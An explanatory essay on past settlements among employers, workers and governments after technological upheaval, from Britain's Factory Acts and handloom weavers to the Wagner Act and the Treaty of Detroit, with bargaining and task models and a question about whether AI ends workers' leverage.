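# Past settlements between capital, labor and the state after technological upheaval, and whether AI breaks the precedent

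## What a settlement between capital, labor and the state is

A settlement between capital, labor and the state is a lasting bargain among employers, workers and a government over who gets what from production and who has a say. Capital here means the people who own firms, machines and land, and labor means the people who work for pay. Industrial countries reached many such bargains between the 1830s and 1950, usually decades after new machinery had upset older ways of earning a living. The bargains covered wages, working hours, taxes, insurance against sickness and old age, the right to form unions, and the vote. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now look back at them to understand why employers and governments once agreed to share the gains, and whether those reasons would still hold if machines came to do much of the work that people do today.

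### Social contract, settlement, critical juncture, labor share

Philosophers and economists use the phrase "social contract" differently, and only the economists' sense concerns wages. Thomas Hobbes, John Locke, Jean-Jacques Rousseau, Immanuel Kant and, in the twentieth century, John Rawls asked which rules people would agree to live under, and held that this agreement, often an imagined one, makes the rules legitimate, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* explains. Economists use the phrase to describe how a society already works, so a social contract in their sense can be unfair or break down. *What We Owe Each Other*, by the economist Minouche Shafik (2021), defines it as the terms on which people cooperate, some legal and some customary: adults contribute, and in exchange others look after them when they are young, old or unable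 to care for themselves. *What Was the Postwar Social Contract, Where Did It Come From*, by the labor relations scholar Thomas Kochan, borrows Rousseau's term for something narrower, the mutual expectations of workers, employers and their communities about work.

A settlement puts part of a social contract into practice through a law or signed agreement that the parties keep to for years. The American deal that *Fortune* magazine named the Treaty of Detroit involved both parts of the definition, who gets what and who has a say. Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers, wanted workers to have a voice in production, pricing and product development. General Motors instead offered raises linked to productivity growth and the cost of living, in return for labor peace. The union did well on pay but gained little say in how the company was run. Other unions then sought the same terms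 from other firms, and Kochan credits this copying with keeping American wages and productivity rising together until about 1980, though women and minorities gained less than white men.

Political scientists use the term "critical juncture" for a short period in which choices are unusually open and have lasting effects, but they disagree about what counts as one. Collier and Collier (1991), in *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies*, define it as a period of significant change that takes distinct forms in different countries and is hypothesized to leave distinct legacies. Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, define it as a relatively short period with "a substantially heightened probability that agents' choices will affect the outcome". On their definition, a juncture can end with the old arrangement back in place, as when a government nearly passes a reform and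 then drops it. They warn that studying only the cases that ended in change leads to weak conclusions. The warning applies to any list of famous settlements, which omits the upheavals that produced no settlement and so cannot show how common they were.

A new machine is also distinct from the critical juncture, the episode of institutional change that may follow it. *Building Blocks and Methodological Challenges* (Collier and Munck, 2017) distinguishes shocks from junctures in this way. The attacks of September 11, 2001, for example, were a shock, and the critical juncture was the remaking of American law afterward. The paper's main example is the first sustained attempt by the state, in each of eight Latin American countries, to support and shape an organized labor movement. These attempts came in different decades, and some governments used them to control workers while others used them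 to mobilize workers. Large shocks do not reliably produce junctures. The Great Depression, which preceded the main American labor laws, did not directly drive the changes that the paper traces in Latin America. Scholars still dispute how open the outcomes of these periods are. Some hold that earlier conditions, such as how tightly landowners controlled rural work, largely fix the result.

Labor share is the simplest measure of how a settlement divides income. *Are Workers Losing to Robots?*, a 2019 Economic Letter from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, defines it as the portion of national income that goes to workers. It equals average pay divided by average output per worker, so it can fall while pay rises. If output per worker doubles and pay rises by half, a labor share of 60 percent drops to 45 percent.

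### Three sources of leverage

Leverage, or bargaining power, is the ability to get better terms because the other side would lose something by refusing. It comes from dependence, and powerful people often depend on those with less power. Monthly Review's *An Exchange* lists the main cases: landowners depend on farm workers, industrialists on factory workers, a prince in some measure on the urban crowd, and the leaders of a modern state on voters at least tolerating them. In these cases, ordinary people get leverage from being needed at work, having a vote, or being able to disrupt or fight.

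Workers who are hard to replace can ask for more. Researchers on labor relations call this structural power, and *Working-class structural power, associational power, and income inequality* (2025) discusses it alongside associational power, which workers gain by organizing. The two work together, since a car plant can easily manage without one machinist, but a strike by a thousand can close it. Studies often measure workers' power by union density, the share of employees who belong to a union, and find lower inequality where density is high. Density is an imperfect measure because it counts members but doesn't show how much employers depend on them.

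*Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2005) distinguishes two kinds of political power. *De jure* power comes from a country's political institutions, which determine who may vote and what a parliament may stop a king from doing. *De facto* power is the ability to revolt, take up arms, or stage protests that are peaceful but economically costly for everyone else. It depends on people's resources and on many of them acting together when each would be safer at home. It is also temporary because crowds go home, whereas political institutions change slowly. People do not believe a promise if its maker can break it once the pressure is gone, which economists call the commitment problem, so they want the vote as a way to keep up the pressure.

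The three overlap, and a general strike can draw on all of them. But a group can have one and lack another. A British mill hand in 1840 could strike or riot but usually could not vote. Pensioners today can vote, though employers don't need their work.

### The bargaining formula

Economists usually represent a wage bargain with a formula that derives from the mathematician John Nash. Let *y* be the value of what a worker and a firm produce together. Let *a* be the worker's fallback, meaning what the worker gets if the talks fail, and *f* the firm's fallback. Economists also say "outside option". The worker's bargaining weight, β, is a number between 0 and 1. Then:

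wage = *a* + β × (*y* − *a* − *f*)

The part in brackets is the surplus, the value that exists only if the two sides make a deal. The worker gets the fallback plus a share β of the surplus, and the firm gets everything else.

Suppose a worker and a firm produce 100 together, the worker's fallback is 40, and the two have equal bargaining weights, so β is one half. If the firm has no alternative to this worker, its fallback is 0, the surplus is 60 and the wage is 40 + 30 = 70. If a machine could earn the firm 50 without the worker, the surplus would shrink to 10 and the wage to 45. The wage would fall without the firm installing the machine or the worker producing any less, because the firm would lose less if there were no deal. If the machine could earn the firm 70, the two fallbacks would add up to 110, more than the 100 the pair can produce. The worker would not accept less than 40 and the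 firm would not pay more than 30, so there would be no deal.

In that last case, the firm makes 70 with the machine, up from 30 without it, so it could replace the worker's lost income of 30 and still be 10 better off. Nothing in the formula requires it to. A government could force it to by taxing the firm and paying the worker, and the worker can press for that through the vote and disruption.

Two economists at the San Francisco Fed have modeled the middle case, in which the mere option of using a machine lowers pay. In *Robots or Workers* (Leduc and Liu 2020), a firm that fails to fill a job can pay a fixed cost to automate it. This option improves the firm's fallback in wage bargaining, which pushes wages down. It also makes posting a job more worthwhile, which creates some jobs. *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations* (Leduc and Liu 2024) uses the mechanism to explain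 why American wages move so little over the business cycle while unemployment moves so much.

But the formula has done badly in one careful test. *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment*, by Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues, studied four Austrian reforms, in 1976, 1985, 1989 and 2001, that raised unemployment benefits for some workers and left similar workers' benefits unchanged. Higher benefits improve a worker's fallback, so the formula, with realistic numbers, predicts that pay will rise by 24 to 48 cents for each extra dollar of benefit. Pay actually rose by less than one cent, and the preferred version of the test rules out a rise of more than three cents. Pay also barely responded among low-paid workers and people just hired out of unemployment.

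Jäger and colleagues suggest that the relevant fallback may be a rival job offer, or that the real threat in a negotiation is to drag it out. Under either reading, workers have leverage only while some employer needs them. The Austrian reforms changed the worker's fallback but not the firm's, so they do not directly test the machine example. The results are still a reason to trust the formula more for the direction of an effect than for its size. Jäger and colleagues also estimate the worker's weight at about 0.1, far below one half. At that weight, the wage in the example is 46 when the firm has no alternative and 41 when the machine could earn it 50, so a worker without a union may have had little pay above the fallback to lose.

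### The main settlements, 1832–1950

The lag in the last column runs from the year in the third column, a conventional starting point for each upheaval. These starting points are Richard Arkwright's first water-powered spinning mill in Britain, the first German railway, the start of rapid factory growth in Scandinavia, and Ford's moving assembly line.

| Date | Country | Upheaval and its start | Terms | Lag (years) |
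|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1832 | Britain | Factory spinning, 1771 | Reform Act: vote for many middle-class men, few workers | 61 |
| 1847 | Britain | Factory spinning, 1771 | Ten-hour day for women and teenagers in textile mills | 76 |
| 1867 | Britain | Factory spinning, 1771 | Second Reform Act: vote for many urban working men | 96 |
| 1883–89 | Germany | Railways and heavy industry, 1835 | Compulsory insurance for sickness, accidents and old age | 48–54 |
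| 1899 | Denmark | Factory industry, about 1870 | September Compromise: employers recognize unions, unions accept employers' right to direct work | about 30 |
| 1911 | Britain | Factory spinning, 1771 | National Insurance Act: sickness cover, and unemployment cover in some trades | 140 |
| 1918 | Germany | Railways and heavy industry, 1835 | Stinnes–Legien Agreement: union recognition, eight-hour day | 83 |
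| 1935 | United States | Assembly line, 1913 | Right to bargain collectively; old-age and unemployment insurance | 22 |
| 1938 | United States | Assembly line, 1913 | Minimum wage of 25 cents an hour; overtime pay | 25 |
| 1938 | Sweden | Factory industry, about 1870 | Saltsjöbaden Agreement: unions and employers set rules for pay talks and strikes | about 70 |
| 1946–48 | Britain | Factory spinning, 1771 | National insurance for nearly everyone; National Health Service | 175–177 |
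| 1950 | United States | Assembly line, 1913 | Treaty of Detroit: raises linked to productivity and prices | 37 |

The lags are rough. Dating German industrialization from the 1850s would shorten the German lags by fifteen years or more, and starting the American count with the railroads and steel mills of the 1870s would nearly triple the lag to 1935. The two longest British lags mean very little, because electricity had arrived before 1911 and two world wars had been fought by 1946. Still, by these dates, no settlement came within twenty years. A spinner who was twenty when Arkwright's mill opened would have been eighty-one at the first Reform Act, which very likely would not have given him a vote.

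Few of these settlements were agreements signed by all three parties. The German state introduced insurance by law, and Sweden's unions and employers signed their agreement partly to keep the state out. General Motors and its union signed the Treaty of Detroit without the government, although a 1935 law required the company to bargain.

There are four competing explanations for these bargains. The first is that new machines eventually created new tasks that people did better than the machines, and employers bid up wages to fill them. The second, power resources theory, is that organized workers won the bargains, and that welfare states grew where unions and labor parties were strong. The third is that rulers conceded the vote, and much that followed from it, because they feared revolution. The fourth is that governments and employers needed workers' willing cooperation, especially in wartime,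 and made concessions to get it.

All four explanations assume that employers or rulers stood to lose something if ordinary people refused to cooperate. AI could change that. In one modelled example in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), AI firms grow large enough to undercut every human employer. Those employers disappear, and wages fall to the worker's fallback, which is 40 in the arithmetic above. The question for each explanation is whether employers and governments would still have a reason to bargain once machines could do the work.

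## First view: new demand for labor raised wages

On the first view, pay rose because employers needed more workers and each worker produced more. In this account, Parliament shortened hours and kept young children out of the mills after better machines and richer families had made long hours and child labor less worthwhile, so the laws mostly confirmed a change already under way.

The best evidence for this view comes from the long run. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2006), the economic historian Gregory Clark argues that unskilled workers gained more from industrialization than landowners, capitalists or skilled workers did. English building craftsmen earned about twice as much as laborers in the thirteenth century and now earn about 25 percent more. Women working in English fields between 1770 and 1860 earned 43 percent of the male wage, whereas unskilled women in Britain now earn about 80 percent.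 Labor's share of English national income rose from about 63 percent in the early eighteenth century to about 75 percent. Clark attributes the smaller pay gap between skilled and unskilled workers partly to lower interest rates, which made training cheaper. Women gained because machines took over heavy lifting, and dexterity mattered more than strength in the work that remained.

In Clark's figures, the per-person earnings of an unskilled couple were 47 percent of average adult income in the 1770s, 46 percent in the 1850s and 57 percent in 2004. The relative gain came after the 1850s, when Britain also widened the vote, recognized unions and set up national insurance, so a comparison over two centuries cannot separate the market's effect from the law's. The early decades are a better test of the market's effect, because British workers then had almost no political power.

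### The handloom weavers

In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of raw cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work. Samuel Crompton's spinning mule cut that to 2,000 hours in 1780, and by about 1795 powered mules had cut it to 300. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) traces how this affected the weavers who turned yarn into cloth.

Spinning machines made yarn cheap and plentiful, but for several decades nobody had a good machine for weaving it. Weavers worked at home on handlooms, and because the trade was easy to learn and took little money to enter, former spinners moved into it. Britain had 108,000 handloom weavers in cotton in 1788 and 184,000 in 1806. Between about 1780 and 1800, which historians call the weavers' golden age, a weaver could reportedly earn 40 shillings for a four-day week. Spinners had rioted against the new machines in 1779,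 but the protests soon died out because anyone the machines displaced could find work weaving.

Then the weavers' pay collapsed, from an average of 240 pence a week in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence in 1830. Cotton factory workers earned about 120 pence in both 1806 and 1820. Adjusted for prices, the weavers' wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820, to roughly a quarter of their golden-age level. A parliamentary committee later calculated that a weaver's weekly income, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat, bought 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds in the years 1818 to 1825.

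Acemoglu and Johnson blame the fall in weavers' pay on the power loom, which did in a factory what the weaver did at home. By the mid-1820s one boy minding two power looms could produce up to fifteen times as much as a cottage weaver. But the machine was probably only part of the cause at first, because Britain had just 2,400 power looms in 1813, and average pay across the cotton industry had fallen by a quarter between 1806 and 1815. Even in 1820, power-loom factories employed about 11,000 weavers, against 240,000 on handlooms. Much of the early fall probably came from crowding, since new weavers kept entering a trade that anyone could learn. Power looms then removed any chance of recovery, and by 1833 there were at least 100,000 of them.

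Few weavers left the trade. Some disliked factory discipline, and the historian David Landes attributed the slow exit to their stubborn independence. Acemoglu and Johnson give more weight to a lack of alternatives. Lancashire had no other booming industry, factories did not hire on a large scale until the 1820s, and machines already did most of the spinning.

### Why Ricardo changed his mind

David Ricardo, the leading British economist of the time, was at first optimistic about machinery. In 1817 he rejected the writer John Barton's warning that it could reduce the demand for labor, and in 1819 he told the House of Commons that it did not. In 1821 he added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, and wrote that his opinions had undergone "a considerable change".

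In the chapter's example, a capitalist starts each year with £13,000 worth of food and other necessities, which go to workers as wages. One year the capitalist has half the workers build a machine. Output of necessities falls by half, to £7,500, and after the usual £2,000 profit, £5,500 is left for the next year's wages. The profit is as high as before, so the capitalist has no reason to regret the machine, but the amount available for wages has fallen by more than half.

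Nobody has found the moment that changed Ricardo's mind. Acemoglu and Johnson think the plight of the weavers is the most likely reason, because from 1819 he sat on the parliamentary committee on the Poor Laws, which heard evidence of workers who could not live on their wages. His early optimism is also understandable, since he formed his views when mechanized spinning was creating work for weavers. In an 1821 letter he took the argument to its limit, writing that if machinery could do all the work that people did, "there would be no demand for labour".

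Clark replies that Ricardo's example depends on a fixed subsistence wage. If wages can fall and firms can swap between people and machines, there is always some wage at which everyone can find work, but it may be too low to live on. Clark's example is England's working horses, whose number fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than 2 million in 1924. Every horse could have kept its job at a low enough wage, but that wage would not have paid for its feed.

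### Engels' pause

The weavers were one trade, and a national economy can prosper while one trade sinks. Robert Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, shows that British workers in general fell behind too. Output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, and the average real wage rose by only 12 percent. Allen named this period after Friedrich Engels, whose book on the English working class appeared in 1845, just as it was ending. Between 1840 and 1900 output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent. Allen's yearly growth rates show the turn:

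| Period | Output per worker, % a year | Real wage, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12 | 0.86 |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03 | 1.61 |

Allen explains both the pause in wage growth and its end without unions, votes or riots. After 1800 the new inventions raised the demand for capital, including mills, machines and housing for the growing towns. Firms could not easily substitute labor for capital, so capital became scarce and the profit rate rose from about 10 percent to over 20 percent. Workers saved almost nothing, so investment had to come from profits and rents. It grew from about 6 percent of national income in 1760 to 11 percent in the 1830s. By the middle of the century there was enough capital to match the new technology, and wages then rose with output. Population growth made the pause worse because each new worker also needed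 equipment and a house. When Allen reruns the model without population growth, wages keep up with output.

Allen's model is the strongest support for the first view. He fitted it only to the division of income in 1770 and 1860, and it still reproduced the timing in between. But the model assumes that workers earn what an extra worker adds to output, which leaves no room for bargaining. Its success therefore shows that the catch-up could have happened without political change, but not that political change made no difference.

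Historians also disagree about how long and deep the pause was. At the low end, Charles Feinstein found that a typical working-class family was less than 15 percent better off in the 1850s than in the 1780s (1998 abstract, reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*). Clark is much more optimistic, estimating that English real wages were probably about 50 percent higher by the 1860s than a century earlier (summarized in DeLong's *The Hinge of Human History*, 2023). Much of the gap comes from the price index used to convert money wages into real ones. Allen's *Pessimism preserved* combined the best parts of both indexes and got a result close to Feinstein's. When Allen used Clark's wage series in the model, the pause became milder but did not disappear.

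A third possibility is that there was little growth to share. Nicholas Crafts, in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (2020), estimates that wages rose 12 percent between 1770 and 1820 and output per worker only 16 percent, according to a summary by the technology think tank ITIF (2020). If Crafts is right, employers kept less of the early gains than Engels believed, and the pause was largely due to slow progress outside a few industries. Acemoglu and Johnson list estimates of real wage growth between 1770 and 1833 ranging from 8 to 40 percent, depending on the wage and price series. The collapse in the weavers' pay appears with any price index.

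### Tasks

Allen's model treats labor as a single input, so it cannot explain why one cotton machine enriched the weavers and another ruined them. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built a model that can, and Acemoglu and Johnson apply it to cotton. Production in this model consists of many tasks, and firms give each task to people or to machines, whichever is cheaper. Automation moves a task from people to machines, which displaces workers. New tasks bring workers back in. In a simple version of the model:

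wage = labor's share of tasks × output per worker

Firms pay for marginal productivity, which is what one more worker would add, and this can fall while average productivity, or output per worker, rises. Suppose output per worker is 100 and people do 60 percent of the tasks, so the wage is 60. A new machine raises output per worker to 110 but cuts labor's share of tasks to 50 percent, so the wage falls to 55. Output per worker would have had to reach 120 to keep the wage at 60. If new tasks then bring labor's share back to 60 percent, with output per worker still at 110, the wage rises to 66.

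The example also shows why a slightly better machine can be worse for workers than a much better one. Both displace people, but only the much better machine makes goods cheap enough to create many jobs elsewhere. Spinning machines cut the cost of yarn so far that demand for cloth soared, and people still did all the weaving. The power loom also raised productivity, but no neighboring trade could take in the weavers. Cheaper cloth also freed little household money for other purchases, because clothing was a small part of spending.

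Acemoglu and Johnson find few new tasks before the railway age of the 1830s and say these tasks spread widely only after about 1850. Railways and heavy industry created new kinds of jobs, and factories began to hire more designers, repairers, maintenance workers and clerks. American methods based on standardized parts, which made unskilled workers more productive, spread to Britain. These dates roughly match the end of Allen's pause, so the task model and the capital model explain the same turning point differently. The two explanations are compatible, since the railways both absorbed capital and created jobs.

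### Schooling

Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz apply the first view to the United States in *The Race between Education and Technology* (2008). New technology raises the demand for educated workers, schools raise the supply, and the pay gap between more and less educated people depends on which grows faster. In 1910 about 9 percent of American eighteen-year-olds graduated from high school, and by 1940 about half did. The supply of educated workers grew so fast that the extra pay for schooling fell in the first half of the century, even though demand for them in offices and modern factories was rising. After about 1980 the supply grew more slowly and the gap widened again, though other economists attribute much of the widening to the decline of unions.

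Schooling does not explain the British case. Allen notes that literacy and school attendance rose little during the industrial revolution and pay ratios between occupations stayed roughly the same, which suggests that employers were not competing for skill. Clark (2005), in *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004*, finds that building workers' wages conflict with theories that put education at the center of the industrial revolution. The American case fits poorly with the view that laws only ratified what the market had done. Taxpayers paid for most of those high schools and local governments built them, so the supply of educated workers was partly a political decision.

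### The Factory Acts

Child labor is the best-known test of whether laws improved working conditions or followed improvements already under way. In 1819 Parliament set a minimum age of nine for work in cotton mills and limited children to twelve hours a day. An 1833 act created paid inspectors, and an 1844 act limited the working day to six and a half hours for most children aged eight to twelve and required them to attend school for three hours a day.

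The economic historian Clark Nardinelli argues in *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (1980) that the employment of young children in textile mills was already falling before the inspectors arrived. Early water-powered mills used many children, and steam-powered mills used far fewer. Rising adult wages also let parents keep children at home. Surveys of the mills support a decline, though they are hard to compare. In a 1788 survey of 143 water mills, children made up two-thirds of the workers on powered machines, and in an 1835 survey of 982 mills, people under eighteen made up 43 percent of the workforce.

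Nardinelli's argument fits the years after 1835 less well. Inspectors started to enforce the 1833 act only after the 1835 factory census. By 1838, on their count, the share of textile workers under thirteen had dropped from 15.9 to 7.9 percent, and new machinery or higher wages seem unlikely to have halved it in three years. The decline later reversed. In figures that the economic historian Carolyn Tuttle reports, children under thirteen rose from 4.7 percent of operatives in 1838 to 10.4 percent in 1869. Fines were low and enforcement was loose, so employers and parents had little to fear from the law.

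The drop in child labor in the 1830s may have been smaller than it appears. *Child labour and industrialization* (You and Tertzakian, 2025) matches children in the records of two groups of cotton mills to the 1851 census and finds that the census missed a third of them. After correcting the cotton figures, it estimates that 58,000 children under thirteen worked in textiles in 1851, compared with the 33,000 inspectors counted in 1838. At the Strutt family's mills in Derbyshire, among the most advanced in the country, children were 18 percent of the workforce in 1838 and 22 percent in 1841. New machines removed children from some jobs, while growing output created others in areas such as winding and carding. The largest fall at the Strutt mills came after 1860. Two large employers may not represent the whole industry, and the records don't cover the years before 1838. But if the pattern holds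 more widely, neither better machines nor the early acts quickly ended child labor in the mills.

### Votes, bargaining rights and the weavers' example

Acemoglu and Johnson agree that new tasks raise the demand for labor, but argue that this was not enough to raise wages. Before 1832 fewer than one in ten British men could vote. The law kept workers from bargaining together, while mill owners in the same area agreed not to hire one another's former employees. In such conditions an employer can keep most of the gain from a better machine, because the worker has nowhere else to go. Cotton factory workers saw little rise in real pay between about 1820 and 1850, even though their industry was the most innovative in the country. The historian E. P. Thompson stressed that the factory also took away home weavers' control over their hours and any say over their pay. On Acemoglu and Johnson's account,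 wages caught up after 1850 because new tasks, a wider vote and stronger unions arrived together.

A defender of the first view can point back to the weavers, who earned excellent wages in the 1790s with no vote and no legal right to bargain. By 1820 they had lost most of that income. Their political rights had hardly changed, but the demand for handwoven cloth and the number of people making it had. Acemoglu and Johnson reply, fairly, that home weavers were closer to small businesses than to employees and could sell to another merchant. This gave the weavers leverage, but it came from competition among buyers and disappeared when market conditions worsened.

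The start of the rise in real wages fits the first view well, because wages were rising by the 1840s and most urban working men could not vote until 1867 at the earliest. After 1860, however, wage growth nearly doubled and outpaced growth in output per worker, just as the vote and the unions were spreading. Allen's model also predicts strong wage growth in those years, but its errors are larger after 1860, when British incomes were affected by cheap imported grain, emigration and foreign investment, all of which the model omits. Politics may therefore have contributed to the faster wage growth after 1860.

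The view is weakest on the parts of a settlement other than pay. Higher output makes social insurance affordable, but it cannot explain why Germany introduced compulsory sickness insurance in 1883 while Britain, a richer country, waited until 1911. The task model also does not guarantee that new tasks will appear. Acemoglu and Johnson think firms and governments can steer AI toward creating them, but warn that firms have so far used it mainly to automate. Clark's wage figures support the most optimistic account of the past, but he expects the pattern to end. He predicted, in remarks quoted by Mother Jones (2009), that a growing number of people would have no marketable skills as computers took over the work that machines had left to people.

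## Second view: organized workers won the settlements

British wages, unions and voting rights grew together after 1860, so the British record cannot show how much workers gained by organizing. The United States offers a better test because Congress gave most private-sector workers the right to bargain collectively in 1935, the share of households with a union member more than doubled by the early 1950s, and pollsters asked about membership during this period. On the second view, American employers shared the gains from the assembly line because workers had organized well enough to shut it down.

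### Power resources theory

The Swedish sociologist Walter Korpi set out the theory behind this view in the 1970s. *Power resource theory revisited* (Refslund and Arnholtz, 2022) quotes a 1978 definition of a power resource as any property that gives someone "the ability to reward or punish another actor". Employers have economic assets such as money and machines, while workers have labor power, meaning their time and skill.

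Korpi (2006), in *Power Resources and Employer-Centered Approaches in Explanations of Welfare States*, explains why employers start with the advantage. Owners can sell their assets or pool them with others, so wealth becomes concentrated among a few people, who can decide how to use it. Workers cannot transfer their skills that way, so labor power stays spread across many people. Workers therefore depend far more than employers on collective action, mainly through unions and political parties.

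People in badly paid jobs face more illness, accidents and unemployment and have less money to see them through. They do better when protection depends on votes than when it depends on what each person can buy, so Korpi expects them to demand social insurance as a right of citizenship. In his account, employers rarely propose such rights and often fight them, but may consent once elections have made resistance costly. (The political scientist Peter Swenson gives employers a much more active part.) Swedish parties behaved similarly. The Conservative Party lost almost half its vote share between 1930 and 1944, then gave up its resistance to costly reforms and backed higher pensions.

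Korpi assumes that both sides can gain from such a bargain. Until the early 1930s Sweden lost more working days to strikes and lockouts, relative to its labor force, than any other country on record. In 1932 a Social Democratic government took office and soon looked likely to stay. Over the following decades workers got a policy of full employment, the most profitable firms got good conditions for investment, and strikes became rare. Korpi finds the same drop, from high conflict before the Second World War to low conflict after it, only in Norway and Austria, the two other countries where social democrats held cabinet office for decades. This pattern fits the idea that workers strike less when they can get what they want from parliament, though three small countries are weak evidence for it.

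The theory also explains why workers sometimes put up with bad conditions for years and then revolt. Korpi models their readiness to act as the desire for change multiplied by the expected chance of success. If the desire stays the same and the expected chance rises from one in ten to one in two, readiness rises fivefold. If the expected chance is zero, workers won't strike, however strongly they want change.

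If Korpi is right, American workers should have gained most when and where they organized, and their gains should have faded as the unions shrank.

### The Wagner Act and the Flint strike

Workers had help in winning the Wagner Act of 1935. Levy and Temin (2007), in *Inequality and Institutions in 20th Century America*, point out that Franklin Roosevelt's administration had no theory of how to revive spending across the economy, and hoped that higher wages and prices would do it. A 1933 law had already encouraged employers and workers to negotiate pay and hours. After the Supreme Court struck it down in 1935, Congress passed the Wagner Act within weeks. In a 1936 Gallup poll, 76 percent of respondents favored unions.

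The act barred employers from firing people for joining a union, required them to bargain with any union a majority of their workers chose, and created the National Labor Relations Board to run the elections. Many large companies ignored it at first because they expected the Court to strike it down too.

On December 30, 1936, members of the United Auto Workers (UAW), which still had no contract with General Motors (GM), stopped work in two GM body plants in Flint, Michigan, and stayed inside. In an ordinary strike the workers leave, and the company can try to bring in replacements. A sit-down strike prevents that, and GM could not easily use force without risking its own machinery. The Flint plants supplied much of the company, so a few thousand people could halt production in other states. In the bargaining formula, GM's fallback fell close to zero because the company could not get to its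 machines.

Police tried to retake one plant on January 11, and the strikers drove them back. A judge then ordered the strikers out. Michigan's governor, Frank Murphy, a Democrat elected the previous November, sent the National Guard to keep order but refused to let it clear the plants. On February 11, 1937, after 44 days, GM recognized the union as the bargaining agent for its members. The strikers had shut the plants themselves, but they might well have lost under a governor willing to use troops against them. In April the Supreme Court upheld the Wagner Act by five votes to four. Two years later it ruled that employers could fire sit-down strikers, which ended the tactic.

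Korpi's formula for readiness to act fits these years well, because workers had long wanted unions but their chance of success was new. Farber, Herbst and colleagues find in *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century* (2021) that the states where the 1935 law and the wartime labor rules later had most effect had seen more strikes than other states since at least 1914. Those earlier strikes mostly failed. The same discontent turned into lasting membership only in the decade or so after 1935, when the federal government took the unions' side.

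Union membership grew more slowly after Flint than the unions claimed. Their reports show strong growth between 1937 and 1940, but in Gallup's polls the share of households with a union member stayed between 11 and 15 percent. The Congress of Industrial Organizations, the UAW's federation, privately concluded in 1942 that its official count was twice the true number. Gallup may have missed some members, since workers who lost their jobs in the 1938 recession stopped paying dues and may no longer have called themselves members.

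### Who the New Deal laws left out

The Wagner Act did not cover farm workers or domestic servants. Congress left the same two groups out of old-age insurance in 1935 and out of the minimum wage and overtime rules in 1938. More than half of Black workers held farm or domestic jobs at the time. Many historians attribute the exclusions to southern Democrats, whose votes Roosevelt needed and whose region relied on cheap Black labor. Others give more weight to the difficulty of collecting payroll taxes from farms and private homes.

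Either way, the people left out had very few power resources. Few belonged to a union, and Farber and colleagues note that Black southerners were almost completely shut out of voting. The Wagner Act also exempted government employees, and railroads and airlines, which had their own labor law. Federal employees gained the right to organize only in 1962, by order of President John Kennedy.

The Wagner Act did nothing for Black workers who picked cotton or cleaned houses, but it helped many who worked in industry. By about 1960, nonwhite Americans were roughly ten percentage points more likely to live in a union household than white Americans of similar age in the same state.

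### The War Labor Board

The largest jump in membership came during the Second World War, when the government needed uninterrupted production. Unions pledged not to strike, companies pledged not to lock workers out, and the National War Labor Board, created in 1942, nearly froze wages. In return, unions at firms with defense contracts could enroll new workers by default and have dues deducted from their pay. The share of households with a union member roughly doubled between 1941 and 1945.

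The board also decided that employers' payments into benefit plans did not count as wages, so firms short of workers could offer pensions and health insurance when they could not offer raises. The Revenue Act of 1942 made these payments cheaper by exempting them while taxing wartime earnings heavily. Levy and Temin add that many people who worked with the board became specialists in labor relations after the war.

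This growth hurt the unions' public standing. Unofficial strikes interrupted munitions production in 1943 and 1944. Even in 1942, 60 percent of respondents to a national poll wanted the government to regulate unions more closely after the war than before it.

The war years don't fit a strict version of the theory well, because the government built up the unions for its own purposes. Korpi saw labor institutions mostly as reflections of how power was already distributed, with rules that spare the stronger side from constant fighting. Refslund and Arnholtz usefully amend this view by arguing that an institution can become a source of power itself and outlast the conditions that created it. Employers, for example, kept collecting union dues after the wartime emergency had passed.

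### The Treaty of Detroit

After the war, the UAW sought more than higher wages. In November 1945 it struck GM for a 30 percent raise and a promise not to raise car prices. The strike lasted 113 days and ended with a raise of 18.5 cents an hour and no promise on prices. In 1948 GM offered a two-year contract with automatic raises, and the union's president, Walter Reuther, accepted it while complaining that business and government were not acting in the public interest. The five-year contract of 1950, known as the Treaty of Detroit, extended the same formula.

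| What General Motors gave | What the union gave up |
|---|---|
| Wages that rose with the consumer price index | The chance to strike over a new contract for five years |
| A further raise of 4 cents an hour each year, as a share of productivity growth | Any say over investment, scheduling and new models |
| A company-funded pension that, with Social Security, came to $125 a month | Its demand for a voice in car prices |
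| Half the cost of health insurance | Seniority in job assignments and the right to protest reassignments, both given up in 1948 |

GM paid because a strike would have been expensive. Levy and Temin quote *Fortune*'s verdict that "GM may have paid a billion for peace but it got a bargain." The company had begun a $3.5 billion expansion that depended on steady production, and its chief executive, Charles Wilson, expected Cold War spending to keep prices rising and workers restless. Chrysler had refused to fund its pensions fully and faced a strike that lasted more than a hundred days and ended only weeks before GM signed.

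Even many nonunion firms came close to matching the terms. Inside the plants, the contract caused trouble because the union concentrated on pay and benefits while complaints about daily working conditions piled up. The bargain was also fragile because American autoworkers won their pensions and health insurance from particular companies, so these benefits depended on the companies staying rich and the union staying strong. Swedish workers had a party in government and won many of their benefits by law, for everyone.

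### How much unions reduced inequality

American income inequality was lower when unions were stronger, but something else could have driven both. Before 1973 no official survey asked individual workers about union membership, so Farber and colleagues used more than 500 opinion polls, mostly Gallup's, that asked whether anyone in the household belonged to a union. Their data start in 1936 and contain about 980,000 responses. Early Gallup interviewers undersampled the South and preferred to work in nicer neighborhoods, so the researchers reweighted the answers to match the census.

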